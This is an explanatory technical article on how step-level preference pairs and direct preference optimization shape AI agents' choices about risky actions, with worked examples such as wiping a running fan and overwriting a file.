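# What branching-step preference pairs teach AI agents about risky actions

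## Agent trajectories, preference pairs and the question of what is learned

A branching-step preference pair, or branch pair, is a training example for an AI agent. It contains a situation and two possible next actions, one safe and one unsafe, and training raises the probability of the safe action relative to the unsafe one. Researchers build such pairs because an agent often carries out most of a task harmlessly and does damage at a single step. The agent may learn from these pairs to recognize what makes an action dangerous, or it may just learn to stop issuing certain commands.

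### Agents and trajectories

An AI agent here means a language model that works on a task by acting, looking at the result and acting again. It acts through tool calls, which are pieces of text in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. A tool call might run a shell command, click a point on the screen or tell a robot to open the fridge. The software then returns an observation, such as the command's output or a new camera image. Many agents also write a sentence or more of reasoning before each call.

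*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind that operates a desktop computer. At each step it receives a screenshot, writes out its reasoning, and then emits a mouse event, a key press or a control signal such as the one that ends the task. Its next output depends on the history, which consists of the user's instruction and all earlier screenshots, reasoning and actions. In practice, only the five latest screenshots are kept and the older text is compressed. The agent can't observe the true state of the computer, which includes settings and processes that no window shows.

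A trajectory is the sequence of the agent's outputs, including reasoning and tool calls, and the observations that the environment returns. A rollout is one run of the agent, which produces one trajectory. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of the agent's outputs, each given everything before it. Observations add no factors to this product because the environment, not the model, produces them.

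### The wet towel and the running fan

In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train a household agent in a simulator and print one of their branch pairs in full. The task is to clean the dust off an electric fan with a paper towel and water from the sink. The agent is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, and it picks one action at a time from a short menu, such as open, close, wipe, switch on or switch off. It has already turned on the sink and soaked the towel, and the fan is running.

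The rejected and chosen outputs differ in both reasoning and action. In the rejected output, which the agent proposed first, the reasoning is that the towel is wet and the fan is dusty, so wiping will remove the dust "as required by the goal", and the action is `WIPE(electric_fan, paper_towel)`. In the chosen output, the reasoning is that turning off the fan "is necessary for safety before wiping it with a wet paper towel", and the action is `TOGGLE_OFF(electric_fan)`.

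The agent's text prompt lists the instruction, the goal, the objects and what the agent can do with them, some rules about washing, and the actions so far, but not whether the fan is on. The agent apparently has to see that in the image, which is the only input that distinguishes this situation from one in which wiping would be fine.

The same episode led to a second correction. After wiping the fan, the agent proposed `DONE()`, the command that ends the task, while the tap was still running. The safe alternative was to turn off the sink first. One step later the agent issued `DONE()` again, this time correctly. The unsafe output in such a comparison can therefore be a command that doesn't look dangerous.

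### Direct preference optimization

A branch pair is a special case of a preference pair, which consists of an input and two outputs, one chosen and one rejected. For chatbots, the input is usually a user's question and the outputs are two answers, and a person marks the better one. In the older method of training on such pairs, developers first fit a reward model, a network trained to score chosen outputs higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, while limiting how far it moves from the original model.

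Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the best possible solution of the two-stage problem and solve it backward for the reward. The reward of an output then equals a constant times the logarithm of how much likelier the output has become under the new model than under the starting one, plus a term that depends on the input alone. A comparison of two outputs for the same input involves only the difference of their rewards, so the extra term disappears. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the probabilities of two language models:

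$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the input, *y_w* the chosen output and *y_l* the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset 𝒟 of such triples. The model in training is π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability it assigns to output *y* after input *x*. The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The ratio ρ(*y*) is therefore the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of output *y*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number β controls how close the trained model stays to the reference.

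The margin is the chosen output's log-probability ratio to the reference model minus the rejected output's, which is the quantity inside σ without the factor β. When training begins, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If the log-probability of switching off the fan then rises by 4 and that of wiping it falls by 6, the margin is 10. With β at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss drops to about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the rejected output's log-probability fell by 10 and the chosen output's did not change.

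Each training update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen output and pushes down that of the rejected one. The push weakens as the model gets better at ordering the pair. In the example, it falls from 0.5β at the start to 0.27β when the margin reaches 10. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

### One branching step or two separate runs

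In an agent's branch pair, the input *x* consists of the instruction, the current observation and the history at one step. The branching step is where a safe and an unsafe trajectory with the same history first differ, and the shared prefix is everything before it. The pair compares two continuations from the branching step. For the fan, the shared prefix contains the two actions at the sink.

A kind of pair that is easier to collect takes two complete rollouts of the same task, one safe and one unsafe, and prefers the safe one as a whole. For example, in a safe run at cleaning the fan, the agent soaks the towel, switches off the fan, wipes it, turns off the sink and stops. In an unsafe run, it first opens a cabinet for no reason, then soaks the towel, wipes the running fan and stops with the tap still on, wording its reasoning differently throughout. The preference label applies to all these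 differences at once, so an agent could reduce the loss by learning to leave cabinets shut. The loss also adds up differences in log-probability over every step, and after the runs first diverge, those steps no longer take place in the same situation.

Lee and colleagues use pairs of this type as a comparison, along with a stricter version in which both runs must complete the task. In the stricter version, the safe run can no longer be preferred just because it succeeded where the other failed, but the safe and unsafe choices still occur in different contexts. In a branch pair, the shared prefix drops out of the comparison, leaving only the text after the split. To build a branch pair, somebody has to return the environment to the branching step and try a second action. That is easy in a simulator that can save and restore its state, but often impossible in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

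### Where step-level pairs come from

The idea of comparing single steps developed in work on mathematics. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, observed that most wrong solutions start out right, so rejecting a whole solution also penalizes its correct opening. They had a model solve problems with known answers, kept the failures, and located the first wrong step in each, by hand or with GPT-4. They then sampled new continuations from the last correct point to get a correct step to pair with the wrong one. Training on about 10,000 such pairs, for fewer than 500 training steps, improved models with more than 70 billion parameters by nearly 3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) later used scores for all the steps of a solution.

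The first results with agents were discouraging. Song and colleagues mainly paired whole failed trajectories with expert ones, but they also tried step-level pairs. In this variant, the agent followed the expert's first steps and then chose the next action itself, and that action was labelled good or bad based on the reward at the end of the run. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, whole-trajectory pairs raised the agent's average reward from 63.1 out of 100 before preference training to 67.4. Step-level pairs with the same settings lowered it to 8.3. With a lower learning rate and a larger β, they gave 62.8, still slightly below the starting point. Song and colleagues suspected that the labels were unreliable, because a final reward is a poor guide to the quality of one action in the middle of a run. They also noted that most environments don't show where a run went wrong, and suggested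 asking GPT-4 to find the bad step.

Xue and colleagues apply the approach of Lai and colleagues to computer use. They compare a failed run with a successful one and look for the first step where the agent's actions differ while the two computers are still in equivalent states. At this "critical forking point" they pair the mistaken reasoning and action with a corrected version. They add a second kind of pair at the next step, when the effect of the mistake is already on the screen. In the rejected output the agent continues as if nothing were wrong, and in the chosen one it stops, describes the unexpected screen and plans a remedy. Their aim is to complete more tasks, and they do not consider harm to the user's files or accounts when choosing the pairs. CausalFlow, one of the methods covered in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also looks for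 steps that cause an agent to fail and pairs them with corrections. The safety work builds pairs in the same way but rejects the step that creates a hazard, even when that step would finish the task.

### What the training could teach

Suppose an agent has trained on the fan pair and a few hundred others, and now switches off the fan before wiping it. At least three different changes in the agent could have caused this.

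Training may have taught the agent risk recognition, which means choosing the safe action because of the features that make the other action harmful, here the water in the towel and the current in the fan. Such an agent switches off a running fan before wiping it, but wipes straight away if the fan is already off and unplugged. We would also expect it to switch off a lamp before wiping it with a wet sponge, even if no training pair contained a lamp.

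Or the agent may have learned command avoidance, meaning that a particular command or tool call has become less likely in every situation. While the fan is running, this agent looks just as careful. Once the fan is off, wiping it is both harmless and necessary, but the command is still improbable, so the agent may try to switch off the fan again or declare the task finished with the dust still in place. The simulator also lets the agent soak objects under the tap, and this agent has learned nothing that would stop it from creating the same hazard by holding a running fan under water. Training could instead make `TOGGLE_OFF` more likely in every situation, so that the agent turns off appliances that somebody needs.

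The last possibility is that training taught the agent to act on knowledge of risks it already had. Large language models have been trained on a great deal of text about water and electricity, and before this training the agent, if asked, would probably have said that wiping a running fan with a wet towel was dangerous. It still proposed the wipe, and its stated reason mentioned the wet towel and the dust but not the current. In the fan scene, an agent that had learned to use this knowledge would behave like one newly taught to recognize the risk. Both would switch off a running fan before wiping it, and would immediately wipe one that was already off. They would behave differently around hazards that the original model could not have described. For example, if a new type of fan kept its housing live for a minute after being switched off, an agent that had only learned to use its old knowledge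 would switch it off and wipe it at once. For familiar hazards, though, a small number of pairs might improve the agent's behavior well beyond the cases in the data.

These changes can also occur together, in different proportions for different hazards. Lee and colleagues raise a closely related question when they ask whether their own agent has learned the structure of hazards or relies on the tasks and objects it was trained on. They also print its output in the fan scene after training. The agent writes that the fan has power and the towel is wet, names fire and electric shock as the danger, and switches the fan off. It could have learned this explanation along with the command rather than recognizing the danger, because its training data included this very scene, with the wipe as the rejected output and a mention of electrical hazards in the preferred one.

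## Which tokens the DPO gradient reaches

DPO scores an output by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If two outputs follow the same history and begin with the same tokens, those tokens add the same terms to both sums, and the terms cancel when DPO compares the outputs. Training on a branch pair therefore acts directly only on the tokens after the split. How much of the gradient reaches the risky action depends on where the pair ends and whether the reasoning or the command comes first. Some variants of the loss also train on the text before the split.

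### The cancellation line by line

A language model predicts each token from everything before it, so the log-probability of an output *y* with *T* tokens is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^{t}\mid x,\,y^{<t})$$

Here *y^t* is the token at position *t*, and *y^{<t}* stands for the tokens before it. The reference model gives a sum of the same form. Let ℓ_t(*y*) be the trained model's log-probability for token *t* minus the reference model's. The margin *m* is then

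$$m=\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\ell_t(y_l)$$

Let *s* be the first position at which the two outputs differ. At every earlier position they contain the same token, and the model predicts it from the same history. So ℓ_t(*y_w*) equals ℓ_t(*y_l*) whenever *t* is smaller than *s*, and these terms subtract to zero:

$$m=\sum_{t=s}^{T_w}\ell_t(y_w)-\sum_{t=s}^{T_l}\ell_t(y_l)$$

The terms are equal whatever values the parameters have, so they cancel throughout training. Differentiating the DPO loss for one pair gives

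$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\sum_{t=s}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w^{t}\mid x,y_w^{<t})-\sum_{t=s}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l^{t}\mid x,y_l^{<t})\right]$$

The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing inside the brackets. It still affects *m*, and through *m* the size of the update.

In the earlier numerical example, the log-probability of the safe continuation had risen by 4 and that of the unsafe one had fallen by 6, for a margin of 10. If both outputs also include a shared prefix whose log-probability has fallen by 2, the chosen side becomes 2 and the rejected side −8, so the margin is still 10. The DPO loss is therefore exactly the same whether developers train on two complete trajectories that are identical up to the branching step, or put the shared prefix in the input and train only on the continuations.

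Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) state this result in *TAB-PO* for a different kind of task. Their models turn patients' messages or scientific abstracts into records in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A correct record often differs from an incorrect one in a single label. *TAB-PO* mentions tool calling only as a possible future use, but the algebra doesn't depend on the task.

They also point out that if the model was unsure of some tokens in the identical opening, DPO does nothing directly to make those tokens more likely. If an agent soaks the towel in only half its runs, training on the fan pair will not make it do so more reliably. Fodeh and colleagues add a second term to the loss. It raises the probability of any token in the chosen output, including tokens that both outputs share, when that probability is below a threshold (0.87 in their main setting).

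### The prefix as input

What cancels is the prefix as text for the model to predict. The model still reads it before predicting anything else.

At the first differing token, call the common history *c*, the chosen token *a* and the rejected token *b*. The network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. That sum is the same for *a* and *b*, so it drops out of the comparison:

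$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)-\log\pi_\theta(b\mid c)=z_a-z_b=(u_a-u_b)\cdot h(c)$$

The vector *h*(*c*) is the network's internal summary of the history, and *u_a* and *u_b* are the output weights for the two tokens. Training can increase the difference by changing the output weights or *h*(*c*). The network computes *h*(*c*) from the entire history, so backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter affects the loss, runs through the layers that processed the soaked towel and the image of the running fan. Training can therefore strengthen the influence of both on the choice of command, even though no token in the prefix is a target.

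In some set-ups, training can change the choice between two tokens only through *h*(*c*). For example, in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trains a customer-service agent by adjusting small matrices added inside the network's layers and leaves the output weights unchanged. The gradient lets the agent learn to use the context but doesn't force it to, because the network could shift *h*(*c*) in the same direction for every history, which would make the rejected command rarer everywhere.

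### What else follows the split

If the pair ends with the divergent action, all the remaining terms belong to that action and any reasoning attached to it. But developers may let both branches continue until the task ends. If the safe action takes 25 tokens and the rest of the safe branch takes another 600, the action accounts for 25 of the 625 remaining terms in that branch, or 4%.

The number of terms does not measure the size of the gradient. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. A token that the model considers 99% likely contributes 0.01, while one at 20% contributes 0.8. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor to measure how strongly training acts on each part of a solution. If this factor averages 0.5 over the 25 action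 tokens and 0.1 over the mostly predictable continuation, the action accounts for about 17% of the total. If the action were the predictable part, its share would be below 4%.

Fodeh and colleagues call this problem gradient dilution. In their two datasets, only 20.0% and 13.4% of the output tokens determine anything the evaluation scores, and the rest are field names, punctuation and the like. To counter the dilution, they gave the important tokens more weight. On a 3-billion-parameter model whose training already included their extra loss term, this raised the score for fine-grained labels from 78.1 to 79.6 and the score for relations between entities from 46.7 to 47.1. The gains are small, so dilution may be only a modest problem there. However, they didn't test the weights on plain DPO in this comparison, and their records have no 600-token tail of later actions.

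Text after the split can also be identical in both branches without cancelling, because the model predicts it from different histories. In the fan commands, for example, `electric_fan` follows `TOGGLE_OFF` in one branch and `WIPE` in the other. Training raises the probability of `electric_fan` after `TOGGLE_OFF` and lowers it after `WIPE`. Lowering it after `WIPE` is more specific than making `WIPE` rarer, since it need not discourage the agent from wiping a table.

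In a longer pair the effect can be harmful. Suppose the agent turns off the sink at the end of both branches. Training then makes that command more likely after a safe wipe and less likely after an unsafe one, so the agent would learn to leave the tap running after it has already made a mistake. The two changes partly offset each other because the histories are similar, but they won't necessarily cancel out. Ending the pair at the branching step avoids the problem but leaves out any example of how to finish the task after the safe action. Xue and colleagues' second type of pair has the opposite effect, since it rewards repairing a mistake.

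### Dividing by length

The shared terms cancel only if they have the same coefficient in both outputs. Some variants of DPO divide each output's log-probability by its length, so that long outputs are not at a disadvantage. In these variants, the shared terms do not cancel if the outputs differ in length.

Safe-Align, a method that Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, propose for household planning, works this way. Their model writes a whole plan at once as a list of actions, and each training pair contains a safe and an unsafe plan whose first *k* actions are identical. The loss uses no reference model and scores a plan by

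$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\left(\mu\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x,a_{<i})+\sum_{i=k+1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x,a_{<i})\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of actions in the plan and *a_i* is its *i*-th action. The constant μ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the shared actions a smaller weight. Training increases the safe plan's score relative to the unsafe plan's, and the loss sets a target for the minimum gap between them.

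Cleaning the fan can take six actions in a safe plan: turn on the sink, soak the towel, switch off the fan, wipe it, turn off the sink, stop. An unsafe plan can take four: turn on the sink, soak the towel, wipe the fan, stop. The first two actions are the same. With μ at 1, their log-probability gets the coefficient β/6 from the safe plan and −β/4 from the unsafe one, which leaves

$$\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{6}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)=-\tfrac{\beta}{12}$$

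The coefficient is negative, so training lowers the probability of turning on the sink and soaking the towel, which both plans need. If the unsafe plan were longer, training would raise the probability of these actions. Safe plans may often be longer, because precautions take extra steps. The table gives the coefficients for these two plans with β at 2, the value Huang and colleagues use.

| Form of the loss | Shared actions | Rest of safe plan | Rest of unsafe plan |
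|---|---|---|---|
| No division by length, any μ | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Division by length, μ = 1 | −0.17 | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| Division by length, μ = 0.75 | −0.125 | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| Division by length, μ = 0 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.50 |

Huang and colleagues also derive a version of standard DPO with the weight μ, meant to reduce DPO's focus on the identical actions. But without division by length, the identical actions add the same quantity, scaled by μ, to the chosen and rejected sides, so they cancel for every μ. Huang and colleagues remark that μ = 1 gives back standard DPO, but so does any other value, because standard DPO already puts no weight on the identical actions. In the length-normalized loss, μ scales a gradient on these actions that exists only because the plans differ in length.

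That makes it puzzling that, after trying values of μ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, they concluded that one should not disregard the identical actions entirely and chose 0.75. Perhaps their data contained enough pairs with a longer unsafe plan for the term to act as extra training on good openings. The result could also be due to chance, since they report single runs. Their training settings also list a supervised term with weight 1.0, which would normally raise the probability of the whole safe plan, including its opening, and could hide a small effect in the other direction.

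Dividing by length did not prevent the model from becoming safer. On a set of 2,027 hazardous household tasks, 82.0% of plans were safe after DPO, 84.0% after SimPO (which also divides by length but has no μ) and 86.4% after Safe-Align. Fodeh and colleagues offer length normalization as an option, and for the 3-billion-parameter model it raised most of their scores slightly and lowered one from 35.1 to 34.8. The broken cancellation seems to do little damage when another term protects the chosen output, but neither experiment isolates its effect.

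### Histories that match only roughly

Tang looks for pairs in finished conversations from tau2-bench instead of returning the environment to the branching step. In this benchmark, an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop, a telephone company or a bank. The aim is to complete more tasks, with no particular focus on safety.

The procedure compares a failed run with successful runs of the same task. It first searches for a moment in a successful run that resembles the point of failure. Both moments must involve the same entity, such as a reservation, and the same type of pending goal, and their sets of known facts must overlap by at least 40%. If no moment qualifies, the procedure lines up the two conversations message by message, treating two messages as equal if the same party sent them and their first 50 characters match.

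Messages can match that far and still differ in meaning. In one run the customer might write "Yes, that is the right booking. Please go ahead and cancel it", and in another "Yes, that is the right booking. Please go ahead and tell me the fee first". If developers put both conversations into the DPO loss in full, the terms for the agent's messages after this point would no longer cancel exactly, even though the procedure still counts the conversations as matching.

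Tang's loss does not contain these terms, because the history of the successful run is the input for both actions. The mismatch instead affects the label, because the rejected action comes from another history, where it may have been reasonable. In the example, the agent in the failed run might have told the customer the correct fee and made its mistake later. The pair would then label this reply a mistake in a conversation where nobody had asked about a fee.

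To reduce such errors, Tang uses the benchmark's own annotations to discard pairs in which the rejected action was correct or the successful run had already gone wrong before the split. This removed 12% to 57% of the candidates, depending on the type of business, and left 161 pairs. The annotations can show that an action was wrong for the task, but not that it was wrong after the history in that pair. This matters more for safety than for most tasks, because a single detail, such as whether the fan is on, can make the same command harmless or dangerous.

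### Reasoning first or command first

Developers also decide which tokens receive training when they choose an output format. Let *r* be the agent's reasoning and *a* its command. If the reasoning comes first, the log-probability of the output splits into

$$\log\pi_\theta(r\mid c)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c,r)$$

The two outputs then usually first differ somewhere in the reasoning. In the fan pair, one gives the dust as its reason and the other gives safety, so the model reaches the command with a different history in each. After writing that the fan must be off, it will almost certainly write `TOGGLE_OFF`, and after writing that wiping removes dust, it will almost certainly write `WIPE`. If both commands have a probability of 0.98 at that point, the factor 1 − *p* is only 0.02, so the commands contribute little to the gradient at first. Training mainly changes which reasoning the agent writes,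 and the command follows from that.

If the command comes first, the split is

$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c)+\log\pi_\theta(r\mid c,a)$$

Now the first differing token lies in the command, and DPO compares `TOGGLE_OFF` with `WIPE` after an identical history. The reasoning that follows can't influence the command, because the agent has already issued it. Training on the reasoning tokens changes how the agent explains a choice it has already made.

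Lee and colleagues trained their agent on text that puts the reasoning before the action, but the JSON format in their deployment prompt lists the action first. An agent that follows the JSON order has to choose a command before writing any reasoning, and the training loss had no term for the probability of a command given only the history. Training can still affect that choice, because the same parameters produce both formats, and a change in the summary *h*(*c*) that leads to cautious reasoning may also favour the cautious command. Their agent did act more safely at deployment, but this result doesn't show how much of the training acted on the choice of command and how much on the wording of the reasoning.

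Tang's first attempt shows that a mismatch between training and use can lower an agent's reward. Tang trained the agent without a planning prompt that it later received in use, and its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. A later version, with the planning prompt in the training data, raised the reward from 0.338 to 0.355. Between the two versions, Tang also improved the planning system and filtered the pairs, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference. Huang and colleagues also have a mismatch. Their formula counts only actions, but in the prompt they print, they ask the agent to describe the plan first.

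Developers who want DPO to compare the commands could begin both outputs with the same neutral description, for example that the towel is wet and the fan is running. Those tokens would cancel like the rest of the shared prefix, but they would still be in the agent's history when it chooses the command.

### Good steps in a rejected trajectory

DPO does not penalize good steps in a rejected trajectory when they belong to a prefix identical to the chosen trajectory's. If a safe and an unsafe trajectory both begin with the agent turning on the sink and soaking the towel, in exactly the same words, these steps cancel, even though developers labelled the entire unsafe trajectory as rejected. People sometimes strengthen Lai and colleagues' objection into the claim that whole-trajectory pairs penalize every good step in the rejected run, which is false for DPO in such cases.

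When a preference pair comes from two separate rollouts, DPO can push down the good steps in the rejected run along with the bad ones. Two runs of an agent that writes reasoning will usually differ within the first sentence, and DPO pushes down everything the agent wrote in the rejected run from there on. Agents that only pick commands from a short menu are an exception, since two separate runs may match for several steps.

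Even where the histories differ, a good step need not become less likely overall. Suppose the agent soaks the towel in both runs, but opens a cabinet first in the unsafe one. Training raises the probability of soaking the towel when the cabinet is closed and lowers it when the cabinet is open. The network will process the two histories in much the same way, so the two changes largely cancel out. Nothing offsets the decrease for a good step that occurs only in the unsafe run. If the agent closed the fridge in the unsafe run and never opened it in the safe one, training makes closing the fridge less likely. Likewise, useless steps that occur only in the safe run become more likely.

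Lee and colleagues report that agents trained on whole-trajectory pairs often became safe by making no progress on the task, as one would expect if training had discouraged useful steps. In the example they print, however, the agent makes progress but acts unsafely. It has to put a peach from the fridge on a dirty plate, and it does so without wiping the plate and then stops. Training on whole trajectories therefore failed in more than one way, and penalizing good steps can explain at most part of the failure.

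In reinforcement learning, the stronger claim is often accurate. The agent generates new runs during training, and many methods apply a single reward for the final outcome to every token of the run. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BranPO*, object that a failed run then counts against all its actions, including those that moved the agent toward the answer. They tested how often a failure is still reversible late in a run, using agents that searched for answers to questions requiring several pieces of evidence. They went back to the point just before the final answer and sampled 32 new continuations. The share of questions with at least one correct continuation was 10% to 25% higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Some of that gain is luck, since 32 tries will beat one, but the result shows that many failed runs had reached a point from which the agent could succeed.

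### Prefixes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also start several runs from one shared prefix. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives each run an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It raises the probability of tokens in runs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in runs with a negative one. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the terms for a prefix shared by every run would cancel, as they do in DPO.

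But the loss that Samanta and colleagues use also divides by the length of each run. If a successful run has 200 tokens and a failed run has 100, with advantages +1 and −1, their shared prefix would get the coefficient 1/200 − 1/100. This is negative, so training would make the prefix less likely. Samanta and colleagues avoid this by masking the prefix, which sets its terms to zero. DPO without length normalization needs no mask because its subtraction already cancels the prefix terms.

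Their method works on problems in mathematics, science and programming whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem until it fails, then names the first wrong step in its own solution. It restarts from just before that step and writes four new continuations. It also makes four ordinary runs from the beginning and learns from every token in them, so it still gets practice with openings.

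As a comparison, they also tested a variant that masks the prefix in the same way but chooses the return point at random. It did about as well as standard GRPO. When the model chose the return point itself, the larger of their two models got the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks and the smaller one on 6. So masking the prefix is not enough, and the location of the split matters too. In the programming tests, at least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the prefix contained no mistake, and in 16.3% when it already contained the first mistake.

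A misplaced split could do just as much harm in a branch pair. Suppose the dangerous step was plugging in a damaged fan, but the branches split only afterwards, when the agent chooses between wiping the fan and switching it off. The command that plugged in the fan is then in the shared prefix. Its terms cancel, as a good step's would, so DPO can't directly make the command less likely.

Zhao and colleagues therefore keep training the prefix. After the split, their update has the same form as the DPO gradient, raising the probability of successful continuations and lowering that of failed ones. The prefix receives the average reward of its continuations, and training compares it with other prefixes for the same question. A prefix with one successful and one failed continuation scores 0.5, so the agent learns to prefer it to a prefix from which every continuation failed. On four question-answering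 benchmarks, their method gave exactly the right answer 42.2% of the time on average, against 38.9% for the best alternative they list. They also changed how they sample continuations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training the prefix. To train the prefix with DPO, developers would have to build another branch pair with an earlier split or add a supervised term.

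## Where probability goes when one risky action is rejected

A branch pair ranks two actions, but an agent usually has more than two available. The probability that training takes from the rejected action has to go to other actions, and some of those may be harmful too. The chosen action can even lose probability along with the rejected one. Researchers described this drop in the chosen action's probability in 2024 and have since proposed several remedies, but most of these do little about harmful actions outside the pair.

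### Three actions, two of them harmful

Suppose an agent has to save a new version of a report in a folder that holds the only copy of the old version. It can delete the old file, overwrite it, or back it up first. Before training, it chooses these actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. In the branch pair, backing up is the preferred action and deleting is the rejected one. Overwriting also destroys the old version, but it isn't in the pair.

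To keep the example simple, treat each action as a single token. The scores that the network exponentiates to get probabilities are called logits. If training lowers the logit of deleting by 1 and raises that of backing up by 1, the probability of overwriting becomes

$$\frac{0.20}{0.70\,e^{-1}+0.20+0.10\,e^{1}}\approx 0.27$$

The logit of overwriting hasn't changed, but its probability rises because the sum in the denominator has shrunk from 1 to 0.73. The table shows this change and three others.

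| Logit of deleting | Logit of backing up | Margin | Delete | Overwrite | Back up first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| −3 | +3 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| −3 | unchanged | 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| unchanged | +3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

If DPO could adjust the three logits directly, it would raise the logit for backing up and lower the logit for deleting by the same amount, and leave the logit for overwriting alone. The probability of overwriting would then stay above 0.20 until deleting and backing up had swapped probabilities, which happens when each of their logits has moved by ln 7, or about 1.95. The last two rows have the same margin and therefore the same DPO loss, but overwriting is almost nine times as likely in one as in the other.

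With changes of −1 and +1, the agent destroys the old report in 63% of cases instead of 90%. This is an improvement, but the agent has not learned to recognize the risk, because it now overwrites the report more often. If it had recognized why deleting is harmful, it would overwrite less often too.

With −3 and +3, the agent destroys the report in only about 10% of cases. Overwriting has become rarer only because backing up now takes most of the probability, so the low rate isn't evidence of recognition. If the disk is too full for a backup and the other two logits stay as they are, the agent overwrites the file with probability 0.85, compared with 0.22 in the same situation before training.

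If only the logit of deleting falls, the result is plain command avoidance. An evaluation that counted delete commands would show a drop from 70% to 10%, but the agent would still destroy the report 70% of the time.

In a real network, the logit of overwriting also changes. This logit is the product of an output weight vector *u* and the summary *h*(*c*) of the history. The pair gives no gradient on the output weights for overwriting, so the logit can change only through *h*(*c*). Training pushes *h*(*c*) in the direction *u*_backup − *u*_delete, which lowers the logit of overwriting if its output weights resemble those of deleting more than those of backing up. Caution about one destructive command can therefore spread to another, but the loss does not ensure that it will.

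### When the safe action becomes less likely too

DPO always makes the chosen action more likely when the three logits can be adjusted freely, but this doesn't always happen in language models. In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) saw the probability of chosen outputs fall during DPO when the chosen and rejected outputs differed by only a few edits. Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this effect, called likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). According to *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), they addressed it by filtering out pairs whose outputs have similar internal representations.

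When both outputs in a pair lose probability, other outputs must gain it. If deleting fell from 0.70 to 0.30 and backing up from 0.10 to 0.08, overwriting would rise from 0.20 to 0.62. The DPO loss would still go down, because the log-probability margin of backing up over deleting would grow by 0.62. Similarly, if a chatbot were trained to prefer the better worded of two refusals of a harmful request, both refusals could become less likely, and some of their lost probability could go to answers that comply.

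Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the effect with the gradients of the two outputs. Let *g_w* be the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability and *g_l* that of the rejected one's. A DPO step moves the parameters by *C*(*g_w* − *g_l*), where *C* is the learning rate times βσ(−β*m*). To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change by

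$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

The inner product ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩ is large when the same parameter changes would make both outputs more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. The chosen output becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than ‖*g_w*‖², and the rejected output becomes less likely only if the inner product is smaller than ‖*g_l*‖². The margin grows either way, by *C*‖*g_w* − *g_l*‖². Here are three combinations of made-up values, with the changes in units of *C*.

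| ‖*g_w*‖² | ‖*g_l*‖² | Inner product | Chosen output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

In the last row, training makes the unsafe output more likely, which is the worst result for safety. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on a dataset of summaries, they saw the probabilities of both outputs rise together in some cases and fall together in others. With standard DPO, both probabilities usually fell, and the rejected output often had the larger gradient, as in the second row.

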